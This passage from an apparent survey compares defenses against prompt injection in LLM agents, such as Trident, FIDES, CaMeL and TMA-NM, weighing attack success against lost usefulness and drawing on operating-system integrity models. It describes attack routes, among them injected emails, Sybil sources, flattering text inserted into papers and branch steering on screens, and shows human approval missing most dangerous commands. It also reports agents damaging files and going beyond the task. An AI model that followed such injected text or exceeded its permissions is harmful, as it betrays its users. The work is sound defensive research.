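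If the influence budget is β bits and the feedback budget is σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions. This assumes that the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' randomness stay the same. With a total of 10 bits, there are at most 1,024 sequences. With both budgets at zero, there is only one, so untrusted data cannot affect the plan. The proof checker Lean has verified this result.

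The budgets are meant to avoid label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they allow little useful work. A planner that revises its plan after every result bases each decision on everything it has learned. Under the low-water mark, one answer about a web page would lower all its later decisions to level 0. Trident keeps the planner at its level and counts the answer against a budget instead.

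Other rules limit the options for the answers. An administrator writes a root policy that neither the agent nor the user can override. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email containing an invoice. The email can affect which of three vendors on file the agent pays, but the account number has to come from that vendor's record, and the payment may not exceed $5,000.

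The researchers tested Trident on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in which the agent nearly always has to read untrusted text before it can finish its plan. They avoided the newest models, which are trained to resist this kind of injection.

| Model | Tasks completed under attack: no defense | Tasks completed under attack: Trident | Attack success: no defense | Attack success: Trident, all requests approved |
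|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 54.2% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 64.4% | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 74.2% | 26.0% | 3.9% |

The last column assumes a user who approves everything Trident asks about. When the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack succeeded. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack because it has to plan before it reads. FIDES completed 75.2% with Sonnet 4.5, more than Trident, when the user could approve calls that its policy had blocked.

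The budgets did little in these tests because the researchers set them too high to run out. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow about 16.8 million (2²⁴) sequences of actions. When the researchers replayed the runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, GPT-4.1's completion rate under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and the attack success rate fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. Most of the protection therefore came from hiding the text and restricting the actions. A budget can stop a planner from learning a long account number bit by bit, but *Trident* acknowledges that even one bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit it.

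Agents on a team have to share their budgets, because five agents with 32 bits of influence each could together let through 160 bits. The researchers tested a coordinator and several specialists with one shared pair of budgets, and again approved every request. One of 90 attacks succeeded, compared with 33 of 90 against a similar team without a defense.

### Agreement between independent sources

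A restricted answer does not help if the user wants to buy from a supplier that is not on any list. The team then needs a new account number that someone vouches for. TMA-NM, the system that labels agents' memories by origin, accepts such a value if two independent trusted sources confirm it.

Counting sources is unsafe if an attacker can create them. In a Sybil attack, for example, one person can put up ten websites that all give the same account number. In TMA-NM the ten websites do not count, because none is a trusted source.

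Louck counts two trusted sources as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, different administrators and no common source of data. A company registry and a bank might qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not. Louck tested what happens when an attacker takes over trusted sources:

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attack success if any trusted source counts | Attack success if sources must be independent |
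|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two sources that share a domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 3 | 0% | 0% |

If two sources each have a 1% chance of giving a false account number, the chance that both are false is at most 0.01% when their errors are independent, but it can be 1% when both copy from one database. TMA-NM records each source's domain, but this record may not show that a registry and a bank both relied on the same forged letter.

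When Louck removed this kind of endorsement from TMA-NM, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. However, the tests supplied the confirming sources. A company may have two good sources for a supplier's account number but none for the price of a chair that the web agent found a minute ago. Without such sources, TMA-NM asks the user, and Louck leaves open how often this would happen in practice.

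### Human approval

Approval can let through anything a person will agree to, so its value depends on how carefully people check. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many actions stop looking closely at them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the approved actions were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

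A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used its data to justify replacing manual review with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in the result. But if the figures are roughly right, fatigue is only part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

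One reason may be that the prompts contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run.

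*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant information is sometimes outside the action. An order for $5,900 of chairs looks fine unless the user remembers approving the same order an hour earlier. Software is better than users at this kind of check, and Trident's rules can limit the number of payments in a task.

Agents can ask for approval less often, but people do not necessarily look more closely at the prompts that remain. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts if it automatically approves commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance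 about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. Compared with participants without such rules, they saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task but approved a larger share of them. The agents carried out 148 such actions, and the participants had approved 133 of them.

Designers should also be careful about letting systems treat past approvals as permission for future actions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Their approvals may have reflected habit or time pressure more than growing trust.

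This evidence makes Trident's perfect result with a careful user look optimistic. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of its requests during attacks showed the attacker's action, so a user would see about 10 to 17 harmless requests for every harmful one. If users missed harmful requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, the attack success rate would be close to the 3.4% to 4.8% in the table, which is still much lower than without a defense. Trident also marks which details in a request came from untrusted text. This might help people notice an attack, but the researchers only simulated the user's decisions and did not test it on people.

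People may review whole plans better than individual prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, so the figure does not show that people catch attacks this way. Still, the purchasing team could ask for approval once, before it pays, and list the seller, the price and the account number, with the source of each.

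### Endorsement that an attacker cannot steer

Endorsement protects little if the attacker can influence it. Progent has this weakness because the model that writes its rules also reads the results of tool calls. On ReplanInject, attacks succeeded 7.0% to 41.8% of the time when the researchers approved every change to Progent's rules. Trident avoids this weakness by showing its rule-writing model only trusted text.

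*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines a property that limits this kind of influence. It combines robust declassification, which stops an attacker from causing a release of secrets, with transparent endorsement. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally explains transparent endorsement as the rule that software may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it can already read it.

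The check for transparent endorsement needs secrecy labels as well as integrity labels, because it depends on what the source of the information could read. Suppose two suppliers send the company confidential quotations. The second supplier cannot see the first one's price, so it writes, "Our price is $1 below your lowest other quotation." A quarantined model with access to both documents works out the number. If the software endorses that number as the second supplier's bid, the supplier wins by using a secret it never saw. Transparent endorsement forbids this, because the number depends on a price that the second supplier could not read. If the supplier had written "$140", the software could endorse it.

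Cecchetti, Myers and Arden enforce both conditions with a type system, which checks a program before it runs. Louck adapts the idea to memory. Let D(x) be the trust level that a defense gives to an item x, and let τ(x) be the item after an attacker has laundered its origin, for example through an agent's paraphrase, without the consent of a trusted party. The defense is non-malleable if, for every item x and every such change τ,

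D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

This version concerns who vouches for a value, not who could read it, so it does not address the trick with the quotations.

For the purchasing team, the principle is that an attacker who controls only untrusted data should not be able to trigger or steer an endorsement. The attacker may supply a price, since the team wants prices from the web, but that price must not determine whether the team endorses it, which options are on the list or which sources count as confirmation.

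A restricted answer fits this principle if trusted software sets the question and the list of possible answers in advance, although the attacker can still choose from the list. Human approval fits less well because an attacker's page can cause an agent to ask for approval of a payment. If the agent also explains why the payment is necessary, the page can influence the explanation. Trident's requests show the exact action and the origin of each detail, which gives the attacker less opportunity to persuade the person approving it.

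Non-malleability does not make an endorsed value true. The second supplier can bid $140 and deliver bad chairs.

### When untrusted text has to influence the verdict

An agent that reviews research papers has to let each paper influence its verdict. Noninterference would require it to give every paper the same score. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes a weaker condition called judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the paper and J(q, d) the verdict. If δ is an addition that should not affect the verdict, then adding it to the paper must leave the verdict unchanged:

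J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

For example, a new experiment may change the score, but a sentence claiming that leading experts admire the paper may not.

None of the 11 defenses the paper assesses guarantees this. CaMeL gets full marks for keeping injected instructions out of the plan and for controlling where data goes, but none for judgment. Judgment is hard to guarantee because checking the equation above requires determining which parts of the paper under review should affect the verdict, and that is a large part of reviewing it. By contrast, software can check whether a supplier is on a list without any information about chairs.

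The four methods of endorsement do not solve this problem:

- **Restricted answer:** The software can limit the verdict to "accept" or "reject", which carries only one bit. But that bit is all the attacker wants.
- **Limit on the total:** A budget of zero would make the verdict independent of the paper, and a budget of one bit is already enough for the attacker.
- **Independent sources:** Several agents can review the paper, but they all read the same text. If each of three reviewers had a 10% chance of being misled, and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. If the same sentence misled all three, a majority would be wrong 10% of the time.
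- **Human approval:** An editor can approve each verdict, but to do this well, the editor would have to read the paper, which is the work the agent was meant to save.

No general endorsement rule can therefore establish that a verdict is sound, but rules can limit the damage from a bad one. The software could let a verdict affect only the paper it concerns and show the verdict to the editor as a level 0 opinion. Developers can also add flattering sentences to papers and count how often the verdict changes. This measures how well the agent resists those sentences, but an attacker can write different ones.

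Judgment integrity would not stop every kind of deception, either. A fabricated experiment is relevant to the verdict, and even a careful reviewer who has only the paper might believe it. Similarly, a price of $120 on a web page should affect the purchasing team's choice, even though the price might be false, whereas the boast "the world's finest chair" should not.

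## What usefulness is lost

Endorsement recovers some of the work that integrity rules block, but someone has to design it for each kind of task, so it matters how much the rules block without it. Operating systems have the longest record of this, because their designers have spent about 25 years trying to make integrity levels tolerable for everyday use.

### Strict integrity in FreeBSD

FreeBSD, a free operating system descended from Unix, has an optional module that enforces Biba's strict integrity policy. When an administrator turns the module on, everything starts with the label "high", so the administrator has to sort users and their files into levels. The FreeBSD Handbook warns that users will lose access to some programs and data.

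The handbook suggests the module for a web server with a narrow job, a test machine or a source code repository, and describes it as less useful on a personal workstation, a router or a firewall. Those last three mostly handle data from outside. Someone at a workstation reads a stranger's email and then edits their own files, much as the purchasing team reads a web page and then pays for chairs.

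If the rules get in the way, the administrator can exempt something from the policy entirely by labelling it "equal". Some exemptions are hard to avoid. *Biba and BLP for Network Services* (Coker, 2008) gives the example of a password file, which has to be at a high level even though any user may run the program that changes their own password in it. Coker concludes that a full version of Biba's model would not work for a typical internet service.

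### LOMAC and self-revocation

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a module that brought the low-water mark to Linux. In an earlier mailing-list message, *LWM* (2000), Fraser explained that the choice of policy put compatibility first and quality of protection second.

LOMAC has two integrity levels. The system's own programs and settings are high, while users' files, downloads and network connections are low. This roughly matches the Unix division between the administrator's files and everyone else's, so Unix already forbade most of what LOMAC forbids an ordinary user.

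The low-water mark causes a problem that strict integrity does not have. Suppose an administrator opens a settings file in a text editor, then opens a downloaded page there to copy a line. The editor drops to the low level, and the system blocks it from saving the settings. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, calls this self-revocation. The program loses access it had a moment earlier and may fail badly because its developers never planned for this.

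The lab's system makes the failure happen earlier by refusing to open a low file if opening it would take away access the program is still using. Programs usually handle this better, since any file might fail to open. The purchasing team could do the equivalent by withholding the web agent's note from the planner until the planner has ordered the printer paper. But an operating system keeps track of which files a program has open, while perhaps nobody knows what an agent still intends to do.

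Taking access away is also technically awkward, because a program can map a file into its memory and then change it without another request to the operating system. Fraser's LOMAC did not control this. A later version, described in DragonFly BSD's *mac lomac.4*, can revoke such shared memory when a program's level drops.

Fraser also had to exempt a few programs from the drop:

- the program that gets a computer's network settings from a server
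- the program that writes the system log
- the remote login program, without which nobody could administer the machine from elsewhere
- a tool that copies a downloaded file to the high level, which an administrator is supposed to use only after checking the file.

LOMAC does not protect the system from an attacker who takes over one of these programs while it is running at the high level.

Early versions of LOMAC allowed more than two levels. In one arrangement, most users' files were at a middle level, above the outside network, and this protected them from a compromised web server. But users then needed one text editor for middle-level files and another for low-level files, and had to remember which to use. Fraser left this feature out of the later version, so users' files went back to the unprotected level.

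LOMAC was unobtrusive after these concessions. *LOMAC* reports that Fraser reinstalled the software on a chief scientist's workstation after fixing a bug and forgot to say so. The chief scientist, who was using the machine only lightly, did not notice for 11 days. However, LOMAC treated all temporary files as low-integrity, so programs that depend on them, such as the editor Emacs, could not run at the high level.

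### The exceptions of 2007

*Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems* (Li, Mao and Chen, 2007) also began with a low-water mark and two levels. Li, Mao and Chen found that many existing programs could not run under the basic policy and that many common ways of administering a computer became impossible. They therefore partly trusted programs, letting a program keep its level after one kind of contact with untrusted data but not after others. The last column of the table shows what a similar exception might look like for an agent.

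| Exception | What it allows | Example from 2007 | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote administration point | Receiving network traffic without a drop in level | The remote login program | The payments agent reads replies from the bank |
| Local service point | Receiving messages from low-level programs on the same machine without a drop | The program that manages windows on the screen | A scheduler receives "finished" signals from the web agent |
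| File processing program | Reading a low-level file without a drop | A text editor | A viewer shows the user a supplier's quotation |
| Special privileges | Using certain protected files or powers even at the low level | A file-transfer server that checks passwords | The web agent adds entries to one protected log |

These exceptions are narrower than LOMAC's. The remote login program keeps its level when network traffic arrives, but its level still drops if it reads a low-level file. A program also normally loses its special privileges if a low-level program started it, which guards against the confused deputy problem.

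Li and colleagues also noticed that one integrity level per file is not enough. A system log contains text from programs that have communicated with untrusted sources, so its contents are untrustworthy, but the log still needs protection from tampering by attackers. They therefore recorded separately whether each file was protected and whether it might be contaminated. A purchasing team would need the same distinction for its record of web prices. The prices are at level 0, but if any level 0 agent could rewrite the record, nobody could later establish what the planner had been told.

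They took the first of these facts from Linux's existing file permissions so that they didn't have to label every file by hand. Their sample policy for a working server listed only 17 programs, and their research group used the server for several months. They then gave an imaginary attacker full administrative access through a network connection. The attacker could not install either of two well-known hacking tools, steal the password file or change a user's web pages. Most operations slowed down by 5% or less.

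The policy stayed small because it places no limits on high-level programs and nobody has to show that a program deserves its exception. A stricter designer might not accept these decisions, but Li and colleagues argue that people will switch off or misconfigure a stricter system if it is too hard to use.

### Windows and the missing rule

Windows has had integrity levels since Vista, and the four main ones are low, medium, high and system. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, ordinary applications run at medium, administrators' tasks run at high, and a few exposed programs, such as Internet Explorer in protected mode, can run at low. Even an administrator cannot turn off the integrity checks.

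By default, however, those checks enforce only "no write-up", so a low-level browser cannot alter a medium-level document. Developers can also stop low-level programs from reading or running higher-level objects, but the design has no rule against programs reading lower-level objects. A medium-level word processor can open a document written by a stranger and remain at medium, so an attacker who uses the document to take over the word processor gets medium-level permissions. This is close to Biba's ring policy, which relies on each program to handle bad input correctly.

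Windows lowers a program's level because of untrusted code but not because of untrusted data. A new program normally starts at the level of the program that launched it, but it starts at its own file's level if that is lower. Language models do not separate code from data, so a team of agents that copied the Windows rules would have little protection against prompt injection.

Windows Vista had to relax even the "no write-up" rule somewhat. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* describes a mode that silently redirects a low-level program's writes to a separate low-level folder so that older programs do not break. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* adds that an administrator's personal settings remain open to medium-level programs, also for compatibility.

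In each of these systems, the rule against reading less trusted data caused most of the trouble. FreeBSD kept the rule and became a poor fit for workstations. LOMAC and the 2007 system allowed such reads but, with some exceptions, lowered the level of the process doing the reading. Windows left the rule out. For agents, the same rule is the main defense against prompt injection, so leaving it out would give up far more protection than it did in Windows.

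### Which tasks agents lose

Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, sort tasks by whether an agent could fix its steps before it sees any data. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data is d, where each sequence includes the tool calls and the final answer. The task is data-independent if some sequence works for every possible d:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d

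Otherwise the task is data-dependent. Costa and colleagues also divide data-independent tasks by whether they need a quarantined model. Their three examples all begin with the user's latest emails.

- **Forwarding:** The user asks the agent to send the top three emails to someone on Slack. The agent fetches the emails and passes them on by name, and no model has to read them.
- **Summarizing:** The user wants a summary of the three emails sent instead. A quarantined model has to read them, but the steps are the same whatever they say.
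- **Scheduling:** The user asks the agent to create a calendar event if one of the emails requests a meeting. The agent cannot know whether to create the event until some model has read the emails and the answer has reached the plan.

Integrity rules allow the first two tasks, though an attacker's email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The third task breaks a strict rule because untrusted text determines whether the agent acts. FIDES can let a yes-or-no answer through only if the policy allows that much influence. Buying the cheapest chairs is data-dependent for the same reason.

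The first three columns of figures give the share of tasks of each type in AgentDojo's four environments. The last two give the share that FIDES completed with its policy checks on and no attack.

| Environment | Data-independent, no model reads | Data-independent, quarantined model reads | Data-dependent | Completed with GPT-4o | Completed with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
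| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

These shares correspond to 26, 51 and 20 of the 97 tasks, so about a fifth of the benchmark is data-dependent. Banking and Slack contain 16 of those 20 tasks.

With a perfect model, FIDES should complete all the data-independent tasks, which make up 95% of workspace, 90% of travel, 56% of banking and 57% of Slack. With o1, it reached that level in banking and was within three percentage points of it in Slack. The comparison is approximate because agents sometimes complete a data-dependent task without the evidence it requires, as FIDES did when it changed a password without reading the suspicious payment's description.

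Users might well want several of the lost banking tasks done. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment or updating the user's details. Reading the file lowers the integrity level of the agent's context, so the checks block the action. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended.

Other losses come from the model's own mistakes. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. The list contained untrusted text, so requesting it lowered the context's integrity level.

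Completion rates can also understate the loss of usefulness. None of the travel tasks can be done without a model reading untrusted text, yet GPT-4o was scored as completing 44% of them in the version that hides all such text. It sometimes recommended the right hotel without having seen a rating. o1 scored 4% in the same version. One likely explanation is that o1 more often followed its instruction to stop when it needed hidden data, in which case its lower score reflects better behavior.

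### Open-ended and screen-based work

AgentDojo may understate the loss for agents with less predictable jobs. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. An agent has to revise its plan as it works, and some of the third-party text it reads contains instructions it needs to finish the task. For example, a shop's page might explain how to apply a discount.

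Helpful instructions create a problem for both main kinds of defense. A filter that removes anything resembling a command would remove the shop's explanation along with an attacker's commands. A system that completes its plan before reading, as CaMeL does, cannot add a step it learns about later. *AgentDyn* tested ten defenses and found that almost all either let through too many attacks or blocked too much legitimate work. This fits CaMeL's poor result on ReplanInject.

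*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the work of operating a computer through its screen is more predictable than it looks, even though an agent has to find each button before clicking it. In the paper's design, a planning model writes a complete plan before it sees the screen, with branches for what might appear. One branch might close a pop-up window, and another might log in if the program asks for a password. A separate model then looks at the screen and reports which situation applies.

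On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because they had a complete plan from a stronger planner to follow. Both figures are best cases, and some setups did worse. Even so, agents using this design can still do some screen-based work.

An attacker who controls part of the screen can exploit the plan's branches by imitating a button or a window, which leads the agent to take a branch that the situation does not call for. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Control-flow integrity permits it because the attacker adds nothing to the plan. A planner that prepares for more situations also gives an attacker more branches to choose from.

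### How labels spread through a team

When several agents work together, the layout of the team can also affect how much usefulness is lost. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to study how far better design could limit label creep before a system has to start removing labels.

The main experiments used 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls. Some calls needed the results of earlier ones, so each task formed a graph of dependencies. The simulation divided the calls among the agents at random and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or handled information from one, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task.

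They measured loss as the share of tool calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one:

loss = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

Some loss is unavoidable, since four sensitive calls out of 20 already make it 20%. Each layout was therefore compared with an ideal one, in which agents have a direct link wherever one needs another's result and no other links. The excess loss is the layout's loss minus the ideal layout's loss.

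The table describes four layouts with five working agents and four sensitive calls. The star also has an orchestrator, and the hierarchy has two managers and a supervisor.

| Layout | How information travels | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Every agent has a link to every other | About 0 points |
| Ring | Each agent has a link to two neighbors | About 3 points |
| Hierarchy | Through managers and a supervisor | About 4 points |
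| Star | Through one orchestrator | About 5 points |

The difference comes from the agents that relay data between other agents. If the records agent sends a sensitive figure directly to the payments agent, only those two agents need the label. In a star, the figure passes through the orchestrator, which then also has the label and can spread it to the agents it serves next. With 20 calls, a difference of five percentage points means one more call, on average, ran under a sensitive label.

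Across nine layouts, including five random ones, teams with denser links lost less usefulness. The rank correlation between density and loss reached −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser layout always lost less. Loss was greater when routes between agents were longer, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. Nine layouts are a small sample, and the two correlations are not independent evidence because density and route length are closely related.

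When Gregory and colleagues lengthened the tasks from 4 calls to 20 in a separate test with one sensitive call, the excess loss grew in the layouts that lacked some direct links.

Adding agents reduced the total loss in every layout, because each agent's separate context keeps some labels from spreading. But someone has to monitor the links between agents. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest using a sparser random network instead. When each possible link had a 30% chance of existing, the network performed nearly as well as a mesh, with about 70% fewer links to monitor.

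Giving the sensitive calls to a few particular agents also reduced the loss in every layout. The ideal layout gained most, so the gap between it and the others widened. No arrangement eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that teams will also need safe ways to remove labels.

The simulated labels mark sensitivity, so applying these results to integrity takes an inference. The inference is reasonable for how labels spread, because a mixture takes the label of its most restricted part in both cases. Untrusted labels should therefore spread through a team in the same pattern as sensitive ones. The advice to group sensitive calls would then mean leaving all web reading to one agent, as the purchasing team does.

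It is less clear how many tasks a real team would lose. The simulation ran no language model, and calls under a restrictive label do not always fail. For example, most of AgentDojo's travel tools can run in an untrusted context, so a label can spread there while blocking few calls. But a single blocked payment can ruin a task even if the other 19 calls succeed.

The simulation also assumes that an agent takes on the label of everything it passes along. Multi-CaMeL passes values by name, so the agent doesn't take on their labels. Its guarantee covers only tree-shaped teams, which include the star and the hierarchy, so a company that switched to a mesh to limit label creep would lose that guarantee. Multi-CaMeL's method might let the company keep a tree without most of the excess loss, though nobody has tested the two together.

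### Comparing the reported costs

The reported effect of these defenses on task completion ranges from a loss of 38 percentage points to a gain of 34. The table lists results for eight combinations of system, model and test.

| System and model | Test | Compared with | Completed before | Completed after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, o3 | AgentDojo, under attack | Undefended agent | 84.0% | 77.0% | −7.0 |
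| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo banking, no attack | CaMeL with policies off | 66.7% | 37.5% | −29.2 |
| FIDES, o1 | AgentDojo, no attack | Undefended agent | 84.0% | 60.8% | −23.2 |
| ELBA, Opus 4.7 | AgentDojo Slack, no attack | ELBA with policies off | 85.7% | 47.6% | −38.1 |
| SPA | AgentDojo tasks split into conversations | SPA with label checks off | 62.5% | 35.3% | −27.2 |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | Three AgentDojo environments, under attack | Undefended agent | 45.2% | 27.1% | −18.1 |
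| Multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 | AssetOpsBench, no attack | Undefended team | 87.5% | 79.5% | −8.0 |
| Trident, GPT-4.1 | ReplanInject, under attack | Undefended agent | 20.2% | 54.2% | +34.0 |

The last column is not a reliable ranking of the systems, because part of the spread comes from the choice of comparison. Comparing CaMeL or ELBA with and without its policies leaves out any usefulness lost to the rest of the design. With GPT-4o, FIDES lost 34.3 points compared with an ordinary agent, but only 10.6 of those points came from turning on the checks.

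Attacks also change the comparison by lowering the undefended agent's score, since an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often fails to do what the user asked. Trident's gain of 34 points came from tasks under attack with a model that was easy to mislead, so it does not show that Trident would help the same model with tasks without attacks.

The loss of usefulness depends at least as much on the tasks as on the system. Only 5% of the workspace tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks, so the same defense will look as if it loses more usefulness when tested on Slack than on workspace. Both figures for CaMeL come from AgentDojo, but the larger loss is for the banking tasks alone.

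Policies and labels also differ. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company does not have a list of the attacks it will face, so it would probably have to distrust more fields, which would block more work.

Percentage points can also mislead when the starting rates differ. Progent lost 40% of the tasks that the undefended agent could do and FIDES lost 28%, even though Progent's drop in percentage points was smaller (18.1, against 23.2 for FIDES). The table also omits the extra time, tokens and model calls that several of these systems need. A fair comparison would run every system on the same tasks with the same model, labels and policies, and would report the time, tokens and model calls used per completed task.

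### Whether stronger models reduce the loss

FIDES gives the clearest evidence on this, because Costa and colleagues ran the same tests with GPT-4o and the stronger o1. The table shows separately how much usefulness is lost by hiding untrusted text and by enforcing the policies. The figures are averages over the four environments, measured without attacks.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed by an ordinary agent without checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
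| Lost by hiding untrusted text | 23.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Lost by turning on the checks | 10.6 points | 16.8 points |
| Completed by FIDES with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The stronger model, o1, removed most of the first loss because it was better at working with text it could not see. The second loss grew, probably because o1 could complete more data-dependent tasks without the checks, which left more for the checks to block. With the checks on, an ordinary agent improved only from 41.9% with GPT-4o to 44.4% with o1.

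Results from newer models support the same conclusion. The four models tested with ELBA included some of the strongest available at the time, but each completed fewer than half of the Slack tasks with policies on. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by 33 points and GPT-5.5's by only 8, but it lowered the score of Claude Fable 5, a very capable model, by 20.5.

Better models should keep reducing the losses from clumsy planning, such as confusing two variables or reading something unnecessary. Costa and colleagues suggest also telling the planning model about labels and policies, which might reduce these losses further by letting it look for a plan the policies allow. FIDES failed an AgentDojo task that required getting a password-reset link from the user's email because the planner could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. A planner with access to the labels could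 search only the trusted senders' messages.

A stronger model does not help when every possible plan breaks the rule. It could compare the chair offers more carefully and notice more fakes, but its order would still be at level 0 until someone endorsed the price.
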